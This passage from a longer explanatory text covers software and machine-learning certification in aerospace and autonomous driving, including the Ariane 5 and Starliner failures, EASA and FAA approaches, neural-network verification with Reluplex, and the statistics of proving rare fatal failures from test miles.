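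3. The specification said that after any such error, the unit must report it and shut down its processor. The backup unit shut down first, and the active unit followed about one data cycle later.
4. The main computer had no working unit left. It misread diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.
5. The rocket veered sharply, broke up and exploded.

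Engineers had looked for this kind of error and found seven variables that could overflow. They protected four and left three unprotected to keep the processor's workload below 80%, reasoning that those three were physically limited or had a large margin. That reasoning was wrong for horizontal speed. The board found no sign that anyone had checked it against trajectory data, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification.

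Shutting down a faulty unit makes sense if the fault is random, such as a broken component, because the backup is probably healthy. Here the shutdown rule switched off two healthy units. The board blamed a habit of assuming software is correct until shown to be at fault, and recommended assuming the opposite.

The supplier could have exposed the problem on the ground by putting a unit on a turntable and feeding it simulated acceleration signals for an Ariane 5 flight. Nobody did so, mainly because the specification did not include that flight path. The later simulations of the whole flight used software models instead of the real units. As with the forgotten autoland warning, the tests could not reveal what the requirements had left out.

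The board praised the quality and traceability of the project's documents. The units had performed well on Ariane 4, but this was evidence only for Ariane 4's flight path. The remedies in ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* include running no unnecessary software in flight, testing the complete system with as much real equipment as possible, and never letting a sensor stop sending its best available data.

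### Starliner's clock

Boeing's Starliner capsule made its first test flight in December 2019, without a crew. It was supposed to dock with the space station. Four months earlier, NASA had accepted that Starliner met the 1 in 270 requirement.

After separating from its Atlas V rocket, Starliner had to perform several manoeuvres at set times, based on a time it had read from the rocket's clock. According to NASA's summary of the investigation, a coding error made Starliner read that clock before the rocket set the correct time in the final part of the countdown. The capsule therefore had the wrong time when it separated and did not carry out the right manoeuvres. It missed its intended orbit and never reached the International Space Station, though it landed safely.

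The mistake was in the connection between two systems, so testing each alone could easily miss it. Boeing had tested the mission in separate pieces and had not run one continuous simulation from launch through the first burn in orbit. A joint NASA and Boeing review made 80 recommendations. The most notable, according to Engadget's *Probe of failed Boeing Starliner launch finds a long list of problems*, was a full end-to-end test before each flight with as much of the flight hardware as possible. The Ariane board had recommended something very similar 23 years earlier.

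After the timer error, engineers also checked the software for later parts of the flight. They found a second mistake, in the sequence for separating the crew capsule from its service module, and corrected it while Starliner was still in orbit. Because they could send a correction, they did not have to rely entirely on the tests before launch. But those tests had missed both mistakes, and the engineers looked for the second only because the first had already spoiled the mission.

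Both errors support NASA's warning against relying on the calculation alone, though they don't prove that the 1 in 270 estimate was wrong, because one uncrewed flight is too little evidence to judge a risk of that size. Starliner's first crewed flight, in 2024, had propulsion problems, and NASA brought the capsule home without its crew. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* (2026) reports that investigators blamed hardware failures, gaps in qualification and cultural problems.

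### Admitting machine learning

In 2021, the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS) had no accepted way to approve machine learning for critical uses. Brauer (2021), an engineer at Airbus, explained in *Handbook: Machine Learning Qualification* that ECSS's software quality rules suited deterministic control programs but not systems that learn.

A working group then wrote ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024), numbered ECSS-E-HB-40-02A. It explains how to choose and check data, and how to train and test models. It also recommends putting the model inside a "safety cage", in which other software limits what the model can make the spacecraft do. The first version concentrates on software in the second, third and fourth of ECSS's criticality categories, which leaves out the most critical. A handbook provides guidance, not requirements, but a list of documents from ECSS (2025)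 includes a new standard on engineering and verifying ML software.

NASA has let an AI model plan drives for a rover that it could not easily replace. On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance made the first AI-planned drives on another planet, covering 456 metres in total. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which operates the rover for NASA, described the drives in *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).

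Nobody can steer a Mars rover live, because a signal takes about twenty minutes to arrive. Human planners normally study the terrain and choose waypoints. This time Claude, a model made by Anthropic, did that work on Earth. It used orbital images and slope data to identify hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, then drew a route and wrote the drive commands.

JPL's engineers ran those commands through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover. *Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) says they verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables, which are readings of the rover's state, to check that the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software. The engineers also reviewed the plan and adjusted it slightly before sending it, according to Particle.news' *Perseverance Completes First AI-Planned Mars Drives Using Claude*. During the drive,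 the rover's navigation software still compared possible paths across the ground ahead.

The engineers had time to check one finished plan before the rover moved, so nobody had to prove that Claude was reliable. A car's perception system produces new results several times a second, too fast for anyone to review each one before the car acts.

The simulation could not remove all the risk, because its accuracy depends on its model of the ground. The Spirit rover got stuck in soft soil in 2009 and never got free, according to R&D World. Two successful drives also provide very little evidence about how often such plans would be wrong. A bad plan could have led to the loss of the rover, but it could not have killed anyone. Under NASA's definitions, ground software needed to command an uncrewed rover belongs in Class B, while software that did the same job for a rover carrying astronauts would be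 in Class A.

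## Can a machine-learning system be certified for an aircraft?

Engineers usually cannot check the output of an ML system aboard an aircraft before it is used, as they can with the rover's route on Mars, so a regulator must decide beforehand whether to trust the model. In the best-documented American case, a small neural network suggests a cruising altitude to the pilots, and a mistake would have only minor effects. Regulators and industry have not agreed on a method for certifying ML in functions whose failure could destroy an aircraft.

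### Why the usual evidence fails

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, relies on a chain from written requirements through design and code to tests. A neural network, a model made of layers of simple arithmetic units, breaks this chain in several places. A joint committee of SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, described the problems in *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (AIR6988, 2021). The aerospace-industry engineers Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a comparison of American and European policy, that the committee concluded traditional methods cannot give enough confidence on their own.

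The first difficulty is writing the requirements. An engineer can require a camera system to locate the runway to within five metres, but cannot write down what a runway looks like in every light and season. The training images supply that information, so a reviewer who reads only the requirements will not notice if the images include no runway half covered by snow.

A trained network lacks traceability too. A reviewer can trace autoland's 50-foot rule to a line of code. A network trained on recorded landings might also raise the nose at 50 feet, but no single weight would contain that number. The behaviour would come from thousands of weights acting together, and the same weights would affect everything else the network does.

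Structural coverage, the measure of how much code the tests exercised, has the opposite problem: it becomes too easy to achieve. A typical neuron with two inputs calculates

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

where the x's are inputs and the w's and b are numbers fixed by training. The program repeats this calculation for every neuron, whatever the input is. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test can therefore reach 100% coverage. Stricter criteria add little. The only decision in the formula is whether the sum is above zero, and in a network of any size the first test will probably put some neurons on each side. Full coverage of a network therefore tells the developer almost nothing.

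Developers must also move the trained model from powerful training computers to a much smaller computer on the aircraft, often storing the model's numbers with less precision, and show that it still behaves the same way.

Most of these obstacles matter less at low assurance levels. Level D requires neither structural coverage nor tracing down to lines of code. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) goes through the Level D objectives and concludes that an ML project can meet them.

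Researchers have since moved up one level, and *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites demonstrations up to Level C, including a network that reads runway signs. Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues built that system and, in *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), describe reaching Level C by using two dissimilar networks for the same job. This helps only if the two networks do not fail on the same images. *DEM* (2024), which proposes certifying a network's individual outputs, notes that no work on certifying networks had reached Level A. The 2026 paper still describes standard methods as insufficient above Level C.

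### Forty-five networks for avoiding collisions

Another approach is to prove mathematically that the finished network has certain properties. The best-known attempt involved ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. When another aircraft comes near, ACAS Xu recommends one of five options: no turn, or a gentle or sharp turn to the left or right.

Engineers originally built it as a table. A computer calculated in advance how good each piece of advice would be in each kind of encounter, so the system only had to look up the answer in flight. The table took up more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to imitate the table, which cut the storage to less than three megabytes.

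The research prototype used 45 neural networks, one for each combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Each network took five inputs: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Each network had 300 hidden neurons and about 13,000 weights, which is tiny by modern standards.

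Engineers can inspect every entry in a table, but a network also gives answers for all the values in between, and tests could miss strange outputs there. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) wrote a program, Reluplex, to deal with this problem.

Reluplex looks for a counterexample. Suppose engineers want to be sure that a network never advises "no turn" when an intruder is close ahead and approaching. They describe such encounters by setting limits on the five inputs, then use Reluplex to search for any input within those limits that makes the network advise "no turn". If it finds one, the network has a fault. If it shows that none exists, the property holds for every input within the limits, which no amount of testing could establish.

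The search is hard because each neuron can be in either of two states. It outputs zero if its weighted sum is negative, and the sum itself otherwise. If the state of every neuron is known, the network reduces to a set of linear equations, which computers can solve quickly. But 300 neurons allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids trying them all by starting without fixing any states and splitting a neuron into its two cases only when it cannot make progress otherwise. The limits on the inputs also rule out one of the two states for many neurons.

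The close-ahead property held for all 42 networks on which the team tested it. Another property, about the score for "no turn" when the intruder is distant and much slower, held for 41 of the 45 networks, and Reluplex ran out of time on the other four. Reluplex also found a fault in one network. When the intruder was far above or below and the previous advice was a gentle left turn, the network was supposed to repeat or cancel that advice, but it did neither for at least one input.

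These proofs are narrow. The close-ahead property covers only intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and within about three and a half degrees of straight ahead, with both aircraft flying fast. The proofs also assume that the inputs are correct, so they would give no protection against a faulty sensor like the one on the Lion Air 737 MAX. Each proof covers a single piece of advice, but avoiding a collision takes a series of them as both aircraft move. Like tests, proofs cover only the requirements someone thought to specify.

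Cofer (2023) reported similarly mixed results for a Boeing collision-avoidance network, which a team including Cofer analysed with Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. When the two aircraft were flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, the network always turned its own aircraft away, as intended. But it did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. This kind of analysis is useful even when it fails to prove the intended behaviour, because it can reveal such failures before flight.

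### Why nobody can prove "detect every pedestrian"

Verification programs have improved a great deal since 2017. In VNN-COMP, an annual competition for them, the leading entries settle most ACAS Xu questions in seconds, and the test problems have included an image classifier with more than 100 million weights. But most of the questions about images cover only local robustness, which means that the network's answer for a given picture stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount, such as two steps on a brightness scale of 255.

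Proving that a system detects every pedestrian would require something quite different. The properties that these programs can check have the form

for every input in region R, the output is in set S

For ACAS Xu, engineers can define R with a few limits on distance, angle and speed. For a pedestrian detector, R would have to be the set of all images that contain a pedestrian. Nobody knows how to express that set as a formula about pixels, and such a formula would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector.

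Local robustness does not fill the gap, because each proof covers only images nearly identical to one photograph. If a person in the picture takes one step to the left, thousands of pixels may change from dark to bright, far more than the proof allows. Repeating the proof for a million photographs would not fix this, and neither would a faster program, because there is still no definition of what to prove.

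Some researchers avoid this problem by using a program that generates images from a few settings, such as a person's position and the time of day. They can then try to prove something about every image the program can generate. The result applies to the real world only as far as the generated images resemble real ones.

The same difficulty affects many of the proposed uses in aviation. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, lists detecting other aircraft, landing by camera and spotting debris on runways, all of which depend on computer vision. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* cites a review which found that no single method is enough at every level, and that formal proof meets only some certification objectives.

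### Europe's approach: assuring the learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has extended its scrutiny from the code to the data and the training. In March 2024, it published the second issue of its concept paper on AI, which sets out *learning assurance*. This is planned work to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. They must also show that the model meets its requirements and works on inputs that were not in its training data.

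A camera system that guides landings shows roughly how this would work. Engineers first define the operational design domain, which covers conditions such as the types of runway, the weather, the light and the range of distances. They decide what images they need to represent the whole domain, then collect and label them. They divide the images into sets for training, tuning and testing the model. Once the model performs well enough on the test set, they freeze it, convert it to run on the aircraft's computer and check that it still behaves the same way. They then test it as part of the larger system in the usual way.

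Engineers traditionally draw development as a V, with requirements down one side and tests up the other. EASA adds a second V for the data and training, and calls the result a W-shaped process.

EASA also wants developers to put a figure on how well the model will generalise. If the test examples are a random sample of the conditions in which the system will work, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality supplies one:

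true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n)

Here *n* is the number of test examples and δ is the chance that the bound is wrong. With 10,000 test images and δ at 1%, the last term is about 1.5 percentage points. A model that got 2% of the images wrong would have a true error rate of no more than about 3.5%, with 99% confidence. Other formulas give tighter limits but, like this one, they no longer apply if the aircraft flies in conditions that the images did not represent. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the company Numalis spent two years looking for practical ways to meet the learning-assurance objectives, according to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence*.

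Developers must also make the system explainable to different audiences. A certifier or accident investigator needs technical detail about how the model reached a result, while a pilot needs a short explanation in time to act on it. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, went further, telling Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses and that humans must remain the only decision-makers.

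EASA accepts that AI may eventually have more authority than that. It sorts applications by how much authority the human hands over to the AI (EASA, 2026).

| AI level | What the AI does | Role of the human |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | No direct interaction with the AI |
| 1 | Supports people in gathering information, analysing it or deciding | Makes the decisions |
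| 2 | Makes decisions or takes actions automatically | Oversees the AI |
| 3 | Runs operations | Little or no intervention in real time |

These levels are separate from assurance levels A to E. An AI that only gives advice could still need a high assurance level if bad advice could lead to a crash. EASA also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. The person's role has to be realistic in abnormal situations, and the role given to the 737 MAX pilots was not.

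### Where EASA's rules stand

The concept papers are guidance, and EASA is now turning them into regulation. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, and describes it as detailed specifications that respond to the European Union's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers Level 1 and Level 2 systems built with supervised or unsupervised learning. Supervised learning trains a model on examples labelled with the right answer, while unsupervised learning finds patterns in examples that have no labels.

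The proposal is general and does not yet connect to the rules for particular parts of aviation. A second proposal, due in 2026 according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025), is meant to make that connection. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reports that, as of 10 September 2026, EASA had not yet responded to the comments on the first proposal or issued the second.

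EASA says it will "initially accept only applications" whose ML components are below Levels A and B, the levels for the most critical functions. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote this position and add that a developer cannot get a lower level for a model just because it is a small part of a larger system. EASA does not seem to have lifted the restriction. It described the initial limit on criticality as deliberate when discussing NPA 2025-07 with Halldale. In June 2026, EASA (2026) announced a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, but it did not mention any change to the limit in the announcement.

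The third issue may loosen it slightly. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post about the draft, a system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower. This would not apply to the most catastrophic failures, and an EASA board would judge each case. If the final version keeps this idea, some functions that now need Level B might be allowed at Level C. It would also change the principle of certification, which has mostly been based on the consequences of a system's failure, with little credit for the accidents the system prevents.

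EASA's caution also shows in the pace of approvals. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. EASA's conference paper of September 2026 still describes AI assistance for aircrew as something companies are exploring, and mentions no approved product.

### A standard that stops at Level C

Aviation regulators prefer to accept the same technical standard, so that a manufacturer does not have to prove everything twice. DO-178C is one such shared standard, and the SAE and EUROCAE committee behind AIR6988 is writing an equivalent for ML, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE.

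*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation of the draft standard to the FAA, describes the scope of the first issue. The standard covers only supervised-learning models that stop learning before they enter service. Developers must still carry out the normal hazard assessment, and they cannot use the standard if that assessment calls for a level above C (A or B). The first issue also leaves out information security and human factors.

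The committee has not agreed on guidance for Levels A and B. It has left reinforcement learning for a later issue, partly because a model that learns by trial and error has no labelled right answers to check against.

The committee had hoped to publish ED-324 in June 2026, after a first SAE ballot that drew about 1,800 comments. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's web page *Artificial Intelligence* still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026 for the standard and June 2027 for supporting information and worked use cases.

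The Level C limit is only as reliable as the hazard assessment behind it. Boeing classified MCAS in normal flight as "Major", which corresponds to Level C. MCAS was conventional software, but if a manufacturer underestimated the hazard of a learned function in the same way, that function would fall within the standard's scope.

### The FAA and the cruise-altitude adviser

The FAA has chosen to start with individual projects and write general rules later. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* tells applicants to use existing methods unless those are clearly inadequate, and to begin with low-risk functions. The FAA's first approvals will cover only "learned" AI, which no longer changes, and not "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in service.

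When a project raises a question that the rules do not cover, the FAA and the applicant can settle it in an *issue paper*, a document that records how the applicant will show compliance in that case. Collins Aerospace, an American avionics maker, used this process for its Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests the best altitude to fly at. A conventional algorithm can do this but needs a lot of computation, so Collins replaced it with a compact neural network.

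In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, Ford, who described the project for Collins, said, "We started small." The company chose the function because the stakes were low, since the pilot can ignore the advice and the function is Level D.

Collins gave the FAA a paper with three kinds of evidence, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues:

- The design of the network, its intended use and the conditions in which it would operate.
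- The training data, including how Collins collected and selected them, and the tools and settings it used for training.
- Test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability.

The FAA and Collins then agreed on a method of compliance and recorded it in an approved issue paper, which applies to several FAA standards for aircraft equipment. Bezzecchi and colleagues see the project as proof that developers can certify new ML functions under the existing process. Cofer works for Collins, so the evidence is partly a company's account of its own success, but the approved issue paper is solid evidence that the FAA will accept a neural network in at least one role.

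The Collins example is weaker evidence about more ambitious uses. Collins already had an algorithm for calculating the recommended altitude, so it could in principle check the network's answer for any input. The ACAS Xu team could similarly compare its networks with the lookup table. A developer of a camera system has no such reference and must rely on people to label the images.

Ford also argued that there is no need to reinvent assurance, and that engineers should judge a function by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether or not it contains a neural network. That argument is persuasive for an altitude adviser. But *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year American project, examines harder cases such as autonomous flight control and recommends new standards and certification processes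 specifically for AI.

### Should regulators judge the process or the finished model?

FAA staff work on ARP6983, but the agency has doubts about the draft. Its main objection is that the draft focuses on how developers build a model and includes too little on evaluating the model that will fly.

The FAA wants applicants to write requirements for certain characteristics of the finished model and then show that it meets them. For the altitude adviser, the applicant would have to show how closely its advice matches the right answers in the data, how large its errors are likely to be in use, and how confident the developer is in those figures. The applicant would also have to show how much the advice changes when an input, such as the aircraft's weight, changes slightly, and whether the data cover every valid combination of inputs. The FAA also wants to know what the model does with inputs outside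 its intended conditions.

This position is unusual for the FAA, which accepts conventional software based largely on its development process. The difference is reasonable because engineers can examine what conventional software will do by reviewing its requirements, design and code. Reviewing a training process shows them how carefully the developer worked, but two models trained by the same process can still behave differently on unusual inputs. Regulators also have decades of experience with DO-178C and almost none with learning assurance.

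The committee can reply that its draft does address performance. Its presentation to the FAA calls the approach "performance-based", with requirements for performance and data quality that come from the system level. A careful process also catches mistakes that measurements miss. For example, if a developer accidentally includes training images in the test set, the model will score well, and only someone who checks how the developer handled the data will discover why.

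The two kinds of evidence therefore complement each other, but neither yet supports Level A. Tests of the finished model, like tests of conventional software, cannot easily show that failures are very rare.

Bezzecchi and two colleagues warn that if the FAA and EASA demand different evidence, manufacturers may have to certify the same system twice, and some useful safety functions might become too expensive to develop. They recommend joint pilot projects and mutual recognition of findings. All three work for companies that would benefit from these changes, but their concern is reasonable.

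### An aircraft that lands itself

Regulators have already approved a system with far more authority than Collins's adviser. In 2020, the FAA certified Garmin's emergency Autoland on the Piper M600, a small turboprop. If the pilot collapses, a passenger can turn the system on with a button, or it can turn itself on. It picks an airport based on weather, fuel, terrain and runway length. It then reports its actions to air traffic control, flies the approach, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine.

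In December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air became the first aircraft to use the system in a real emergency, landing near Denver after losing cabin pressure. The two pilots were conscious and chose to leave the system in control.

Garmin's published descriptions of Autoland mention satellite navigation, stored data about terrain and runways, weather reports and set criteria for choosing an airport, but no learned component. Autoland could still contain ML, though the task as Garmin describes it does not require any. Engineers can write down the rules for this task, trace them to the code and test them under DO-178C.

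This is possible because Autoland does not have to recognise much. It gets the runway's location from a database and the aircraft's position from satellites, so it does not need to find either in a camera image. It also does not check the runway for vehicles or other aircraft. It broadcasts its planned actions by radio and depends on controllers and other pilots to keep the runway clear.

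## Can testing show that fatal failures are rare enough?

Garmin's engineers could test Autoland against written rules. A learned system has few such rules, so the obvious alternative is to run it for a long time and count its failures. That works well for frequent failures, but testing for fatal ones takes much longer than most people would guess.

### Three divided by the rate

Suppose a system fails at random, at a constant rate of r per hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is

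e^(−rn)

where e is about 2.718. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below r needs a test so long that a system failing at rate r would have only a 5% chance of getting through it cleanly. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives rn = 2.996, or roughly

n = 3 ÷ r

The same formula works for miles. Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would take three billion hours without a failure to demonstrate. One aircraft flying day and night would need about 342,000 years to fly that long, and a thousand aircraft would need about 342 years.

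Cars have an easier target because human drivers kill people much more often than that. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet, the forerunner of Waymo's, drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

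A death during the test makes it longer. By the same reasoning, the fleet needs about 435 million miles in total if one person dies and 578 million if two do. Even a fleet with a fifth of the human death rate would have a 45% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles, and so of needing a longer test.

### Why a modest improvement takes billions of miles

If a fleet caused 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, it would cause an average of 2.4 deaths over 275 million miles, compared with three for human drivers. That difference is too small to detect by counting deaths over that distance.

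Kalra and Paddock estimate that detecting a 20% improvement over human drivers would take about five billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the autonomous fleet about 43. Chance alone typically moves a count of 43 up or down by six or seven, so a gap of 11 is only just large enough to be convincing. A test of that length would have only a 50% chance of detecting the improvement, and raising that chance to 80% would take 11 billion miles. For a 5% improvement, it would take 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years of driving by a hundred cars.

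Testing for more common events takes far less driving. A fleet could show that it matches the human rate of reported injuries by driving 3.9 million miles without one, and the human rate of reported crashes by driving 1.6 million miles without one. But showing that a fleet causes 20% fewer injuries than human drivers would still take 161 million miles, which a hundred cars would need more than seven years to drive. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence of safety, for injuries or for deaths, before the public used the cars. A commercial fleet can collect miles much faster than a test fleet, but the public bears the risk while it collects them.

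### Debugging and backups do not shorten the wait

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, examines possible ways around these long test times. It considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for 1.1 million years, on average, before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take about 114 years.

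Developers can try to predict a program's final failure rate from how fast the rate falls as they fix faults, but reaching a very low rate can still take impractically long. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment in which removing bugs from one program cut its chance of failing on a given input from 98% to less than 0.1%. If progress had continued at the same pace, the testers would have had to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years.

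Engineers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But engineers would have to show that the failures are independent. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours because their programmers made similar mistakes. Engineers could test the system for 100 years and would probably see no joint failure. If they then assumed independence, they would think the system was hundreds of times safer than it is.

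Programmers make similar mistakes. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

### Even odds

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean record says about the future. For an observer who knew nothing about the system beforehand, they found that after t hours without a failure, the chance of a further s hours without one is

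t ÷ (t + s)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. Rushby compares 100,000 hours of testing with a billion hours in service. On the same basis, a system that completed that testing without failure would have about a one in 10,000 chance of completing that service without one.

A developer's good track record provides only limited reassurance. If a method has produced ultra-reliable systems in all ten attempts, and there is no other evidence about it, the same kind of reasoning gives a 1 in 12 chance that the next system will not be ultra-reliable. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that better statistics could not solve the problem, because there was too little evidence to work with.

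In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini stood by the basic message of their earlier paper but objected that some readers had used it to defend aviation's practice of setting no failure rate for software. The two researchers thought engineers should still state how confident they were, even when the answer was uncomfortable.

### Starting with some confidence

The even-odds result assumes no prior knowledge, but an aircraft's developers have evidence from years of reviews, analysis and tests. *Conservative Bayesian inference* takes that evidence into account. It is Bayesian because it starts with a belief and updates it as new evidence arrives, and conservative because it fills every gap in that belief with the worst case. Rushby credits the theory to Strigini, Povyakalo, Littlewood and Zhao at City University in London.

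It starts from the chance, p, that the software has no dangerous faults at all. Faultless software will survive any length of service, so

chance of n hours without failure = p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)ⁿ

where q is the chance per hour that faulty software fails. Nobody knows q, so the method uses whichever value gives the most pessimistic prediction. If p is 90%, then after t clean hours the chance of another t is at least 97%, instead of 50%. The chance of lasting nine times as long again is at least 93%, instead of 10%.

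Rushby suggests that this could justify putting an aircraft into service in steps. Flight tests would support flying a few aircraft for the first six months, and that experience would support flying more for the next six. If something went wrong, the operator could ground the fleet and fix the problem.

All of this depends on the 90% confidence, which in aviation comes from the kind of development evidence that a learned model largely lacks. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) acknowledges that a driverless car's software cannot be expected to be fault-free. The version of the method for cars therefore starts instead from some confidence that the failure rate is below an engineering goal.

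*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) compares a requirement of 69 million miles with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. The saving comes entirely from the starting belief. In the worst case, all the remaining doubt falls on cars that are only just worse than human drivers, and the number of death-free miles needed for 95% confidence is

n = ln(19 × (1 − c) ÷ c) ÷ (r − g)

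where r is the human death rate, g is the goal and c is the starting confidence that the car meets the goal. If the goal is a hundredth of the human rate and c is 90%, the answer is 69 million miles. If c is 50%, the answer is 273 million, and the saving has almost disappeared. To get the lower figure, a developer would have to justify 90% confidence in no more than one death per nine billion miles before the test began.

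*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) suggests that such confidence could come from strict verification of subsystems and failure-free simulation. These might be enough for a simple emergency-braking monitor, but they seem much less likely to be enough for a network that has to recognise pedestrians.

The method also becomes stricter when failures occur. In the 2019 paper's example with 43 deaths, it requires 10 to 20 times as many miles as other statistical methods. The 2022 paper adds that consecutive failures require more testing than the same number spread out. This matters for driverless cars because their errors tend to cluster, as when two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup.

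### Waymo's 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles on public roads with no human driver in the vehicle ("rider-only" miles). That is almost exactly the distance in the 2016 report, but that distance applies only if nobody died.

Waymo reports fatal crashes and crashes that caused serious injury as a single category. It reports 55 fewer of these crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 95%. Those two figures imply that its vehicles were in three such crashes, and the results by city imply that one was in Phoenix and two were in the San Francisco Bay Area. So at most three of the crashes in this count were fatal. The count leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo vehicle and crashes for which the company had not yet obtained a police report.

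The possible answers lead to quite different conclusions. The table assumes one death in each fatal collision and uses the 2013 national death rate.

| Fatal collisions | Miles needed for 95% confidence | Confidence after 271.3 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 94.8% |
| 1 | 435 million | 79% |
| 2 | 578 million | 57% |
| 3 | 711 million | 34% |

None of them reaches 95%, and Waymo itself says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

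A fatal collision is also not necessarily a failure of the software. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so it would include one in which a speeding driver hit a Waymo car waiting at a red light. That is fair in a comparison with human drivers, whose death rate also includes people who were not at fault, but the count is weak evidence of whether the software is dangerous.

Software updates cause a more serious problem. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), test miles support a claim about reliability only for the version of the software that drove them. Jang's paper on setting insurance rates, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), treats each release as a sudden change in the risk. Waymo's total grew by roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, the company would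 have to leave one version unchanged for about a year and a half to drive 275 million miles with it.

Waymo replies that safety researchers routinely pool different versions of a technology, as they have for automatic emergency braking, and that recent miles make up most of its total. This is a good defence of the figures as a record of what the fleet has done, but a weaker basis for predicting how the next release will perform. Littlewood and Strigini noted that there is no limit to the damage a bad fix can do, so confidence in a fix must come largely from running the new version for a long time.

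The evidence is also weaker for new places. Waymo had driven only 8.6 million miles in Atlanta. Even without a death, that distance alone could show only that the death rate there was below about 35 per 100 million miles, which is more than 30 times the national average. Miles from other cities help if the driving is similar, but Jang warns that a new city does not carry the same risk as those where the cars already operate. Waymo's five areas get no appreciable snow, and its cars have driven too few freeway miles to compare with human driving. The 271 million miles therefore provide little evidence about freeways, the roads involved in Waymo's November 2026 recall for entering closed lanes.

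The human benchmark is uncertain as well. The national death rate includes motorcycles, heavy lorries and rural highways, which are poor comparisons for a robotaxi in a city. If human drivers on Waymo's streets had half the national death rate, the required death-free distance would double to 550 million miles.

### Twenty thousand rare hazards

Fixing faults as they appear can make a fleet much safer at first and then almost stop helping. In an example with invented numbers, a driverless car has 20 common hazards and 20,000 rare ones. Each common hazard causes a dangerous error once every five million miles, and each rare one does so once every 20 billion miles. One dangerous error in a hundred kills somebody. Engineers notice every error and fix its cause perfectly.

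| Hazards | Deaths per 100 million miles at the start | After 50 million miles | After 271 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 common | 4.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 20,000 rare | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Total | 5.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Over the first 50 million miles, the car's risk falls by four-fifths, to about the human average. Over the next 221 million, the engineers fix some 220 faults, none of which they had seen before, but the remaining risk falls by only about 1%. Halving the remaining risk would take about 14 billion miles.

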